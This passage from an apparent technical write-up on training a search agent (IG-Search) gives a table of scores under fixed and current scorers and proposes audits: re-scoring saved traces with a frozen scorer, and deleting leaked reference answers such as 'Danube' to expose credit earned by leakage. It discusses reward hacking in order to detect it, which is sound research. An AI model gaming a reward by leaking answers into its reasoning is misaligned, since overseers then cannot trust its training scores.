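|---|---|---|---|
| Current searches, current policy as scorer | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Current searches, step-1 policy as scorer | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Step-1 searches, current policy as scorer | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

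The training curve in the first row rises throughout, but the searches' scores from the fixed scorer hardly improve after step 100. The third row shows that the original searches, unchanged, would earn 0.23 more by the end of training. If the second row had risen to 0.55, most of the improvement would have come from better searches.

This check would take little compute. In IG-Search, computing the gains took about 15 seconds of each 251-second update on eight GPUs, and an audit could use far fewer traces than a training batch. Repeating the check with an unrelated scorer would show whether the result depended on the first scorer's mistakes.

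A fixed scorer still gives credit for leaked answers, so the audit needs a further step. The software could delete the reference answer wherever the policy wrote it in a saved trace, then score the trace again. If a trace identifies Vienna as the capital and mentions its river, deleting "Danube" might lower the answer's log-probability only from −0.2 to −0.7, because the remaining text still supports the answer. If a trace contains only "Probably the Danube", the same deletion might lower it from −0.2 to −2.9.

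The deletion would have to include equivalent forms of the answer but keep the search results, which are legitimate evidence. It would also miss some bad reasoning. The earlier trace with the wrong capital but the right river would still get a high score even after "Danube" was deleted.
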